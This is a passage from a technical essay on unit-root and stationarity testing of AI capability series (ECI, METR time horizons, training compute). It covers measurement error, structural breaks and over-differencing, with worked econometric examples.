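KPSS errs badly in the other direction, toward rejecting stationarity. On the filled series, without a correction for autocorrelation, the statistic rises from 0.12 to about 7, more than thirty times the 1% critical value. This happens because the formula counts each day the series spends on one side of its trend line as new evidence. An analyst who ran both tests at the 10% level would reject both nulls and might start looking for long memory or a break, even though both rejections resulted from filling in the series.

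Interpolation adds autocorrelation to the changes. In the worked series, quarterly changes since mid-2024 have an autocorrelation of 0.14. Joining the quarter-end values with straight lines gives daily changes with an autocorrelation of 0.99, because every day within a quarter has the same change. The growth rate then appears to wander slowly, as it would in a series with d = 2, and the analyst may difference once too often. Interpolated values also contain information from the future, because the value on a given day depends on the next record, so they can't be used to judge how a forecaster would have done at the time.

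### Measurement error

Write y(t) for the true value, a random walk with drift, and x(t) = y(t) + m(t) for the measured one, where m(t) is an independent error. The measured changes are

Δx(t) = b + e(t) + m(t) − m(t−1).

An error that makes one measurement too high raises the change into that period and lowers the next change by the same amount. Econometricians call this a negative moving-average term. It gives successive changes an autocorrelation of

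−σ_m² / (σ_e² + 2σ_m²),

where σ_m² is the variance of the errors and σ_e² the variance of the true shocks. The figure lies between zero and −0.5. Every true shock still lasts forever, but the measured series keeps correcting itself, and the Dickey-Fuller test mistakes the corrections for a return to trend. It then rejects a unit root that is really there.

Ng and Perron (2001), in *Lag Length Selection and the Construction of Unit Root Tests*, simulated 5,000 random walks with moving-average terms of different strengths. The table shows how often the DF-GLS test, with a trend and 100 observations, wrongly rejected the unit root at a nominal 5% level. Their moving-average coefficients of −0.5 and −0.8 correspond to error variances of 2 and 20 times the shock variance.

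| Lags in the test | Error variance 2× shock variance | Error variance 20× shock variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 98% |
| 2 | 18% | 82% |
| 5 | 8% | 29% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% |

Adding lags lowers the error rate because the regression can then treat the reversals as short-run noise. The usual information criteria choose too few lags when the moving-average term is large, so Ng and Perron designed modified criteria that penalize short regressions more heavily in such cases. Schwert (2002), in *Tests for Unit Roots*, a reprint of a 1989 paper, found that tests in the Phillips-Perron family are more sensitive to a misspecified model than a Dickey-Fuller regression with many lags. Ng and Perron cite his result that these tests' false rejection rate can reach 100%. Nine quarters of ECI leave almost no room for extra lags, so none of these findings helps much with that series.

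METR's intervals show how large the errors can be. Its January table (METR, 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes (95% interval 117 to 480) and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes (170 to 729). Each interval is about two doublings wide, while the measured gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.58 of a doubling. If the errors are normal on a log scale, their standard deviation is roughly half a doubling. If true quarterly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.37 doublings, the error variance would be about twice the shock variance, as in the middle column of the table above.

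That comparison overstates the problem, because the models face the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, all the horizons come out too high, and an error common to every model cancels when the analyst calculates changes between models. METR's intervals include this common error because they describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. METR (2026) describes the uncertainty in comparisons between models as somewhat smaller than the separate intervals suggest. If three quarters of the error variance were common, the part that distorts the changes would fall from twice the shock variance to half of it. It is hard to determine the common share from the published figures, since METR (2026) computes the interval for each model independently.

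Some measurement errors are shared by only some of the models. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks are too high, they inflate the horizons of the strongest models, one after another, and hardly affect the weak ones. Such an error builds up over several releases and looks like a lasting shock or a faster trend. Slow-moving errors like this one push a test away from stationarity, while independent errors push it towards stationarity. A frontier series also turns some independent errors into slow-moving ones, because a model that sets a record through a lucky measurement keeps it until another model scores higher.

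### Revisions and the 16-hour ceiling

Evaluators also revise published values. For its January 2026 edition, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. From the original GPT-4 to GPT-5, the estimates double 4.7 times in the old edition and 5.9 times in the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR's longest trend joins old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for later models, so the result of a unit-root test on that series may reflect the join between the two sets of estimates.

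In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. The old method penalized steep slopes, which made each curve slightly too shallow and tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR reports that the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. This uneven correction changes the slope of the trend, whereas a uniform 20% cut would have lowered the whole series by about a third of a doubling without affecting the changes between values. Adding corrected values to an uncorrected series creates a permanent downward shock.

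Errors are largest near the upper end of the suite. Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so there is little evidence about where a strong model starts to fail. METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, shows how much then depends on a few results:

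- Changing the data so that the model succeeds on every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better performance, lowers the horizon to 9 hours, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks.
- Adjusting for noise in the human times lowers it to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain.

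If an analyst treats values beyond 16 hours as ordinary data points, the noisiest observations will have the most influence on the slope of the trend. Capping them at 16 hours would make growth appear to stop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next set of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Longer tasks should raise the ceiling, but changing the task suite creates another join in the series.

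### The choice of scale

Unit-root tests check whether gaps tend to shrink, for example from 5 points to 3, which assumes that a point means the same throughout the series. If the logarithm of a measure is a random walk with steps of constant size, the steps in the measure itself grow as it rises, so its changes are not stationary. Granger and Hallman (1991), in *Nonlinear Transformations of Integrated Time Series*, examined how transformations affect unit-root tests. Corradi (1995) replied in *Nonlinear Transformations of Integrated Time Series: A Reconsideration*, which revisits whether a difference-stationary series remains difference-stationary after it is transformed. *Testing for unit roots and non-linear transformations* (1998) describes a common case in which the ADF test indicates that a variable is stationary in logs but non-stationary in its original units.

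Rescaling the ECI values can change the test results substantially. Ho and colleagues found their capability score roughly linear in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a scale that behaves like the horizon in minutes would be an exponential of ECI. One such scale doubles every 5 ECI points, or about every four months at the recent pace. It ranks the nine quarters identically, but its curvature changes the Dickey-Fuller t-statistic with constant and trend from −3.13 to about +4.5. It also raises the estimated carry-over from 0.18 to 2.1, which would mean that shocks more than double every quarter.

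Granger and Hallman proposed a test that gives the same answer under any transformation that preserves order. Fotopoulos and Ahn (2003), in *Rank Based Dickey-Fuller Test Statistics*, describe its statistic as a Dickey-Fuller statistic computed from ranks instead of the observations. The test is useless for a frontier series. The nine quarterly values rise every time, so their ranks are 1 to 9, a straight line with no departures to test.

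The trend in log time horizons can also depend on the tasks used to measure them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the log of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons rose through the easier range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, so some of the growth in log horizons over those two years may reflect the tasks more than the models.

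Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that the difficulty extends to every available measure of AI capability, because none has an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Benchmark scores show that one model is better than another but not by how much. ECI does give distances between models, but these depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. Other curves can fit the scores equally well, and if each benchmark can have its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models. For time horizons, Lewis points out that treating minutes as units of capability leads to an absurd result. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so one update would count for more than all the AI progress before it.

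He also doubts that ECI and time horizons confirm each other. Both combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones, and the newer tests appear to separate models of similar ability more sharply. Steady improvement would then look faster once models reached the newer tests, which could explain why both measures bend upwards in 2024.

Lewis's argument is less of a problem for forecasts of the measure itself. Whether the frontier ECI will reach 170 by a certain date and whether its departures from trend persist are both questions about published numbers. Neither requires the index to be a valid scale for capability in general. An analyst can also express a shock in time rather than in index points. If a model reaches a score four months before the trend curve does, it is still four months early after any order-preserving rescaling of both the scores and the curve. This removes the arbitrary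 units, but the analyst still has to choose the shape of the curve.

Even if plausible scales differ only slightly, the differences can matter for stationarity tests. Lewis himself accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture of ECI intact, and he puts the correlation between ECI and the models' simple rank order at about 0.97. That is reassuring for estimates of average growth, but stationarity tests remove the broad trend and work with what remains. Departures from the line since mid-2024 are mostly under 3 points, on a series that rises by more than 30, so a mild bend in the scale could create or erase them. It is therefore sensible to run the test on more than one defensible scale and to distrust a result that holds on only one.

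### Remedies

The easiest improvement is to sample at regular intervals. Taking the value at the end of each quarter, as in the worked series, spaces the observations equally and avoids adding hundreds of invented ones. It cannot recover what happened between records, and a record set by luck still looks like persistence.

A series built from all models, such as the average score of each quarter's main releases, can fall as well as rise and gives less weight to a single lucky result. But the average also depends on the mix of models, so it falls if companies release more small, cheap ones in a quarter, even if no company has lost any ability. Restricting the series to flagship models reduces this problem. Epoch AI's named releases are close to a flagship-only series, but they need a correction for lasting differences between companies.

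Missing-data methods leave empty dates empty. The analyst specifies how the true value evolves between measurements and lets uncertainty grow with the gap. State-space models do this and handle measurement error as well. They consist of one equation for the unobserved true value and another for the measurement. For a random walk with drift they are

y(i) = y(i−1) + b·g(i) + e(i), where e(i) has variance σ²·g(i),

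x(i) = y(i) + m(i), where m(i) has variance s(i)².

Here i numbers the measurements and g(i) is the time since the previous one. The analyst takes s(i) from the published interval instead of estimating it, so that a noisy measurement counts for less. Suppose the model predicts GPT-5's log horizon with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, and the measurement's standard deviation is 0.52 doublings. The best estimate then moves 37% of the way from the prediction to the measurement, because 0.4² is 37% of 0.4² + 0.52². A trend-stationary version replaces the first equation with one in which the departure from the line shrinks by a factor that depends on g(i). The analyst can fit both versions to the same data and compare how probable each makes the measurements.

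For time horizons, the errors need a full covariance matrix because the AI models are tested on the same tasks. An analyst could estimate this matrix by drawing random sets of tasks and re-estimating every model's horizon on each set. METR resamples separately for each model, which loses the covariances. The analyst can also treat any estimate above 16 hours as showing only that the true horizon is at least 16 hours, since figures beyond that are unreliable. Even with both refinements, there are only a dozen or so measurements, and the likelihoods of the two versions may still be too close to tell which fits better.

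## Changes of trend that look like unit roots

The series in the worked example is flat through 2023 and rises from 2024 on. A structural break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, and a series can return quickly to its trend both before and after one. But ordinary unit-root tests allow for only one straight trend line, so they tend to misclassify a series with a bent trend as a random walk. This can happen with any AI series whose growth changed pace, including the patent counts of Guidetti and colleagues.

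### Perron's argument

In 1982, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long US economic series and found a unit root in all of them except the unemployment rate. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) says this result led many researchers to see permanent shocks as normal in economic data.

In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, the economist Pierre Perron (1989) argued that two events had made economic series look as if they had unit roots. The crash of 1929 lowered the level of most series, and growth slowed after the oil price shock of 1973. He could reject a unit root in 11 of the 14 series once he allowed for the crash, and in postwar quarterly output once he allowed for the slowdown. He concluded that the crash and the oil shock were the only shocks with persistent effects.

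To see how the error arises, suppose a series without shocks grows by 2 points a quarter in the first half of the sample and 3.75 in the second, close to Epoch AI's estimates for ECI before and after April 2024. A single least-squares line runs below the series at both ends and above it in the middle. The largest gap is about 3 points with 14 quarters and about 22 with 100 (own calculation). Because the gap changes by 0.9 points from one quarter to the next, each large gap follows another of nearly the same size, and a Dickey-Fuller regression estimates a carry-over close to one.

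More data makes a change of slope look more like a unit root, because the estimated carry-over tends to one as the sample grows (Haldrup, Kruse and colleagues, 2012, *Unit roots, nonlinearities and structural breaks*). A shift in level also biases the estimate towards one. Longer series eventually overcome the low power of unit-root tests in short samples, but Perron showed that the failure caused by a change of trend persists however long the series is. KPSS also tends to reject stationarity for a series with such a change.

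### Tests with a known break

Perron's remedy is to put the break into the trend:

y(t) = a + bt + θU(t) + δV(t) + n(t).

U(t) is zero up to the break and one afterwards, V(t) counts the periods since the break, and n(t) is the departure from the trend. If δ = 0, the level jumps but the slope stays the same, as in 1929. If θ = 0, the slope changes without a jump in level, as in 1973. Perron's third model allows both changes. The analyst fits this trend, subtracts it and runs a Dickey-Fuller regression on the remainder. Both hypotheses include the break, so the test compares a random walk with a break to a trend-stationary series with a break.

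A line that can bend fits a random walk more closely than a straight one, so the walk looks more stationary. The critical values must therefore be stricter, and they depend on where in the sample the break falls. For a break near the middle of a long sample, the 5% value is roughly −3.9 for a change of slope and −4.2 for a change of both slope and level, compared with −3.41 for a straight line.

These values assume that the analyst chose the date without looking at the series. Lawrence Christiano and other critics doubted that 1929 and 1973 were chosen this way. Economists had seen the charts before they picked the dates and might have picked different events if the trends had changed at other times.

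### Tests that search for the break

Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews addressed this criticism in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock* (1992). Their procedure runs Perron's regression once for each possible break date, usually excluding dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, and keeps the most negative t-statistic.

The lowest of many t-statistics is lower than a typical one even if the series has a unit root, because a random walk usually has a turn somewhere that a bent line fits well. If an analyst tested ten break dates at the 5% level and the tests were independent, at least one would reject a true unit root 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates use almost the same data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. For a change of slope in a long sample, searching for the break date moves the 5% critical value from roughly −3.9 to about −4.4.

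The stricter values reversed many of Perron's results. Byrne and Perman tabulate what successive studies found for the 13 series that Nelson and Plosser had classed as having a unit root.

| Study | Breaks allowed | Choice of date | Unit root rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Plosser, 1982 | 0 | – | 0 of 13 |
| Perron, 1989 | 1 | Fixed in advance | 10 of 13 |
| Zivot and Andrews, 1992 | 1 | Searched | 3 of 13 |
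| Lumsdaine and Papell, 1997 | 2 | Searched | 5 of 13 |

Zivot and Andrews used critical values simulated for short samples. With their values for long samples, they would have rejected the unit root in six series. With either set, the number of rejections fell mainly because the test now accounted for the analyst's choice of break date.

Another problem with their test is that its null hypothesis is a unit root without any break. A random walk whose drift changes midway fits neither hypothesis, and the test may reject the null because of the break. Byrne and Perman describe a remedy that Junsoo Lee and Mark Strazicich published in 2003. It allows up to two breaks under both hypotheses, so a rejection is evidence against the unit root itself. The test estimates the trend as if the series had a unit root, then checks whether departures from that trend shrink. Dukpa Kim and Perron offered another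 solution in 2009. Haldrup and colleagues explain that if a first test finds a clear break, and the analyst can date it precisely enough, the less demanding critical values for a known date apply again.

Jushan Bai and Perron's 1998 method dates breaks but does not test for a unit root. For a given number of breaks, a computer tries every possible set of break dates, fits a separate trend to each segment, and keeps the set with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the data and the trends. The analyst then adds breaks as long as each one improves the fit by more than chance would, again using critical values that allow for the search. In its usual form, the method assumes that departures from the broken trend are stationary, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a series has breaks or a unit root.

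### All fourteen quarters

On the nine quarters of the worked series since mid-2024, the Dickey-Fuller regression with constant and trend gives an estimated carry-over of 0.18 and a t-statistic of −3.13. On all fourteen quarters, the estimated carry-over rises to 0.64 and the t-statistic weakens to −2.47 (own calculations, like all results for the worked series below). The 5% critical value for thirteen changes is about −3.8.

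The KPSS result moves in the same direction. Without a correction for autocorrelation, the statistic is 0.223, above the 1% critical value of 0.216, compared with 0.123 on nine quarters. An analyst reading the two tests together would now classify the series as difference-stationary. With a correction at one lag, the statistic falls to 0.141, which is enough to reject stationarity at 10% but not at 5%.

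This happens because the series was flat in 2023, which took it from well above the straight line to well below it. If the frontier had instead risen through 2023 and early 2024 along the line it has followed since, the same fourteen-quarter regression would give a carry-over of 0.19, though the t-statistic would still be only −2.6.

Moving the start one quarter at a time shows how sensitive the result is.

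| First quarter used | Number of values | Estimated ρ | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 14 | 0.64 | −2.47 |
| 2023 Q2 | 13 | 0.49 | −2.79 |
| 2023 Q3 | 12 | 0.30 | −2.80 |
| 2023 Q4 | 11 | 0.31 | −2.00 |
| 2024 Q1 | 10 | 0.42 | −1.70 |
| 2024 Q2 | 9 | 0.18 | −3.13 |
| 2024 Q3 | 8 | −0.28 | −2.88 |

The test does not reject a unit root for any of the seven start dates, since the 5% critical values for samples this small run from about −3.8 to −4.4. But the estimated persistence ranges from a shock that reverses within a quarter to one that keeps almost two thirds of its size. The mid-2024 start gives the strongest evidence against a unit root. Choosing the starting quarter gives an analyst much the same freedom as choosing a break date, and the analyst should discount the result accordingly.

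Adding a break to the trend uses all the data and makes the choice explicit. The next table compares several trends by the sum of their squared gaps from the data, which is larger when the fit is worse.

| Trend removed | Sum of squared gaps | Estimated ρ | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 123.9 | 0.64 | −2.47 |
| Two lines that meet at the end of 2023 | 21.9 | 0.33 | −2.47 |
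| Two lines that meet at the end of March 2024 | 23.3 | 0.50 | −2.03 |
| Separate lines, the second from 2024 Q2 | 18.0 | 0.18 | −3.53 |
| Separate lines, the second from 2024 Q3 | 12.3 | −0.08 | −3.36 |

Adding one bend to the trend line removes more than four fifths of the squared gaps. If the two lines must meet, the bend fits best at the end of 2023, and March 2024 fits almost as well. If the level may jump as well, the best second line starts in the third quarter of 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

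Every broken trend lowers the estimated carry-over, but none leads to rejection of a unit root. The t-statistics fall short of the critical values for a known break (roughly −3.9 when the lines meet and −4.2 when they are separate), and the correct values are stricter still because the break dates were chosen from the data. The low estimates are also weaker evidence of temporary shocks than they appear, because separate lines split fourteen quarters into two short samples, and a random walk typically yields an estimate of about 0.25 from eight changes. Allowing for a break therefore removes most of the apparent evidence for permanent shocks but does not provide good evidence for temporary ones.

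### Evidence that AI progress changed pace

The case for a break in 2024 is stronger if the break appears in more than one measure. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted each candidate curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

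The first three measures sped up relative to a straight line from 2023 onwards. Across them, one line for reasoning models and another for the rest predicted best. The reasoning line starts with a jump and rises two to three times as fast. For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools, rewards skills that developers have not targeted in recent training. It also notes that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, too little to search reliably for a break.

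The three accelerating measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This makes it convenient to train models on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. The break may therefore be specific to such tasks. The three measures are also less independent than they seem, because developers aimed the same training methods at all of them.

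Splitting models by type also differs from a break in time, because companies kept releasing models without reasoning after 2024, and those models continue on the slower line. In the frontier series the split looks like a break because reasoning models began setting the records. Several smooth accelerating curves also predicted well. Epoch AI judged how close the other curves came to the best one by leaving out data points and checking whether the ranking changed, a method it calls approximate and not a formal test.

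Ho and colleagues built a detector for such accelerations. It fits two connected lines to the frontier, estimates from the data where they meet, and reports an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. On the actual data, it placed the bend in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the detector's threshold. If the date is right, the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, cannot have started the change, because it came several months later.

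Ho and colleagues tested the detector on artificial data. They generated hundreds of models and 30 benchmarks, assigned each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, and doubled the pace of progress at a known date. With moderate noise, the detector found the acceleration within two to three months. But on data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They call their method "ad hoc" and suggest that time-series statistics could supply a better one.

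The false alarm rate may be higher in practice. The artificial models scatter independently around a straight line, so the test data are trend-stationary by design. A random walk with drift strays from its line for long stretches, and two connected lines fit such stretches well. Byrne and Perman point out that unit roots and breaks each affect the evidence for the other. Analysts will tend to find breaks if they assume stationary departures from the trend, and a unit root if they assume a constant drift.

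METR's doubling times show the same pattern as ECI. In METR's January 2026 edition, the time horizon doubles every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If growth had been constant, the start of the sample would affect only the precision of the estimate. However, the three samples overlap, so they are not three separate findings, and the last contains only a few years of noisy measurements. A random walk in the log horizon with a run of above-average steps since 2024 would produce the same sequence.

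Training compute has the longest record, going back to the 1950s. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues divided it into three eras. Compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months once deep learning took hold. From late 2015, they identified a separate group of large-scale models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, and whose compute grew somewhat more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute of frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or doubled every five to six months. If that single rate is right, the frontier series has one break, around 2010, and the third era results from how the models were grouped.

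Recent figures are compatible with that rate. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 (own calculation from Epoch AI's estimates; Epoch marks its Grok 4 estimate as speculative). So growth in ECI and time horizons sped up in 2024 without a matching acceleration in the compute used for the largest training runs. A search found no published break-robust unit-root tests of training compute, ECI or time horizons.

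### Disputes over the shape of the curve

A trend with the wrong shape distorts the test results in the same way as a missed break, because a straight line through a path that curves upwards also leaves persistent gaps. Fitting a curve does not always solve the problem. A quadratic through the fourteen ECI values halves the sum of squared gaps to 63.4, but the estimated carry-over is still 0.63 because a smooth curve cannot follow a flat year and then a sharp rise.

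With so few data points, several trend shapes fit about equally well. A 2026 reanalysis of METR's task results, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together. It compares a straight line in ability over time, which means exponential growth in the time horizon, with a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four predict left-out results almost equally well.

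The straight line predicts a one-month horizon in September 2028, while the quadratic predicts it in November 2027. For a 125-year horizon, the predicted dates are July 2032 and December 2029. The levelling curve almost never reaches either horizon. The reanalysis treats the times humans take on the tasks as exactly known, so its ranges around these dates are too narrow.

Adding older models creates a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fits well. The kink is roughly where the newer edition of the data begins, so part of the apparent break may come from joining two editions. A reader pointed out in a reply that the older results still help to rule out some shapes, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period. After refitting with the older data, the curves were about as hard to tell apart as before.

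Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reach the opposite forecast using METR's data. They fit an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, falls on 6 June 2025. METR had concluded from a similar fit that any inflection lay far in the future.

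Much of the difference comes from the scale used to measure errors. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a doubling counts the same at one minute as at one hour. Ge and colleagues minimize errors in minutes, so the few latest models have nearly all the influence on the fit. On their measure, the S-curve's average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison, because METR's curve was not fitted to minimize errors in minutes and both errors were calculated on the data used for fitting.

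Later measurements count against the simple S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after that point, and METR's older edition put it at about 138 minutes. A curve that passed close to GPT-5 would therefore have a ceiling of no more than about four and a half hours, or seven if scaled up by the 55% that METR's newer edition added to GPT-5 (own calculation). METR has since measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate is very uncertain, but it is hard to reconcile with either ceiling.

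A more elaborate model, also from Ge and colleagues, holds up better. It multiplies an S-curve for the underlying language model by another for reasoning. The first curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier measurements cannot distinguish the two. Horizons beyond 16 hours would be the most informative, but METR considers its measurements in that range unreliable.

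The result of a stationarity test depends partly on which curve is fitted to the trend. A stiff curve leaves long swings in the residuals that resemble a unit root, while a curve with enough coefficients follows every swing and leaves only brief deviations, which look stationary. Comparing curves by how well they predict later data, as Epoch AI did, reduces the risk of overfitting. Several candidates still remain, so the analyst should check whether the test gives the same result for each.

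### Whether frequent breaks are a unit root by another name

Sceptics object that a trend that breaks often enough is a random walk. Haldrup and colleagues partly support this by describing a unit-root process as one whose level shifts in every period. They also discuss a model that connects occasional breaks to random walks, in which the underlying level shifts with probability p in each period and otherwise stays the same, with temporary noise added. If p = 0, no shock lasts; if p = 1, the level is a random walk; and for values in between, some shocks last and others fade. In a long enough sample, even rare shifts make the series behave as if d = 1, and in shorter samples they can look like long memory.

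Suppose the level shifts about once every five years (p = 0.05 a quarter) and a typical shift is 6 points. The shifts then add 0.05 × 6² = 1.8 to the forecast variance each quarter, as would a random walk with steps of about 1.3 points. But there is an 81% chance that no shift occurs over the next year. If none does, the old trend line gives the better forecast, because a forecast that starts from the latest value carries a temporary departure forward. Over ten years, the chance of no shift is only 13%. The objection is therefore largely wrong for forecasts a few quarters ahead, though it mostly holds for forecasts a decade ahead.

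The breaks that researchers report in AI series are mainly changes of slope, which strengthens the objection. An extra 1.75 points a quarter adds 7 points after one year and 70 after ten. If the slope changes often, growth behaves like a random walk, and the series resembles one with d = 2. A forecaster who replaces a unit root with frequent slope breaks therefore gets more long-run uncertainty.

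The frequency of such breaks is almost unknown. The worked series covers three and a quarter years and contains one break. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, a 95% interval for that rate runs from one every seven months to one every 130 years (own calculation). Longer series help only if the same causes operated throughout, and few of the developments that drove compute growth in 1990 or 2010 have much to do with reasoning models.

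Perron's conclusion required his two breaks to come from outside the process that generates ordinary economic fluctuations, so that an analyst could treat their dates as fixed. A financial crash or an oil embargo might qualify. New training methods are harder to treat this way because they are among the main drivers of AI capability growth. In the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, long-run exponential growth is a succession of separate technologies, each of which surges and then levels off, so growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. On that view, the arrival of reasoning was a large instance of the ordinary process, and a forecaster who removes it from the data as a special event loses the best available evidence of how large the next surprise could be.

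## Over-differencing and how to detect it

Over-differencing means differencing a series more times than necessary, which adds artificial negative autocorrelation. Many analysts difference a series as a precaution when the tests cannot separate a unit root from a stable trend. Standard practice also encourages differencing because, as Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt point out in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity*, the usual tests reject a unit root only when the evidence against it is strong. If the series is trend-stationary, the precaution over-differences it.

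### What differencing does to a stable trend

Take the trend-stationary model y(t) = a + bt + e(t), with independent errors of variance σ², and subtract the previous value:

Δy(t) = b + e(t) − e(t−1).

After differencing, the slope of the trend is the average change. Each error appears twice, first with a plus sign and one period later with a minus sign. Each change therefore contains two uncorrelated errors with variance σ², so its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Successive changes share one error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ² and their autocorrelation is −σ²/(2σ²) = −0.5. Changes further apart have no errors in common, so their autocorrelation is zero.

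If a series rises by 3 points a quarter and a temporary shock adds 5 points in one quarter, its quarterly changes are 3, 8, −2, 3 and 3. The −2 occurs only because the shock ends. In a random walk with drift, the same shock would be permanent, so the changes would be 3, 8, 3, 3 and 3.

If a share ρ of each departure carries over to the next period, differencing multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ) and gives a first autocorrelation of −(1 − ρ)/2.

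| Carry-over ρ | Variance of changes ÷ variance around trend | First autocorrelation of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −0.50 |
| 0.18 | 1.64 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

All four series in the table are trend-stationary, so differencing any of them is a mistake. But differencing raises the variance only when less than half of a departure from trend carries over to the next period. When the fraction is 0.9, the changes look almost exactly like those of a random walk.

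### A moving average without an inverse

Over-differencing produces a first-order moving average, e(t) + θe(t−1), with θ = −1, which statisticians call a moving-average unit root. An analyst observes the changes and has to work back to the shocks, e(t). When θ = −0.5, the current shock equals the latest change's deviation from its average, plus half the previous deviation, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The weights shrink toward zero, so a few recent changes are enough to approximate the shock, and the moving average is invertible. When θ = −1, every past deviation has a weight of one, so the sum does not converge and the moving average is not invertible.

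Adding up all past changes rebuilds the level of the series, which differencing removed. A model with only a few lagged changes recovers part of it. If the slope is known, the best forecast from k past changes has an error variance of σ²(k + 2)/(k + 1), which is 1.5σ² with one lag and 1.2σ² with four. A forecast from the trend line itself has an error variance of σ².

Over-differencing also makes the estimated growth rate less precise. The average change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of periods, so it ignores the values in between. If the series is trend-stationary, with nine quarterly values and the ECI frontier's 1.58-point scatter around its line, the average change has a standard error of 0.28 points a quarter, compared with 0.20 for the slope of the fitted line (own calculations, like all results for the worked series below). With forty values, the standard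 error of the average change is 2.6 times that of the slope. An analyst who treats the eight changes in the nine-value series as independent would report a standard error of 0.61, more than twice the correct 0.28.

This loss of precision is avoidable if the model includes the moving-average unit root that differencing creates. Davis and Song (2011), in *Unit roots in moving averages beyond first order*, difference a linear trend with independent noise and show that the slope estimate from such a model is as precise as the one from the original regression.

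### Signs of over-differencing

The derivation suggests two quick checks, neither conclusive. A round of differencing was probably unnecessary if it raised the variance or left a first autocorrelation near −0.5. However, unnecessary differencing may not raise the variance when departures fade slowly, and measurement error pushes the first autocorrelation of a differenced random walk towards −0.5. If the error variance were 4.5 times the shock variance, that autocorrelation would be −0.45.

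Another check is whether the estimated θ equals −1. Ordinary inference fails here because the estimate is often exactly −1. In Davis and Song's simulations of series with a true moving-average unit root, this happened in 59% of samples of 25 observations and 63% of samples of 1,000. When the model also includes an average change, as any rising AI series requires, the share exceeds 95% in large samples. Estimates also pile up at −1 when the true coefficient is only close to −1, so an estimate of −1 is weaker evidence of over-differencing than it appears. Detrending may also produce a unit coefficient. Davis and Song describe climate series that had one after detrending, probably because the filter had removed all slow movement.

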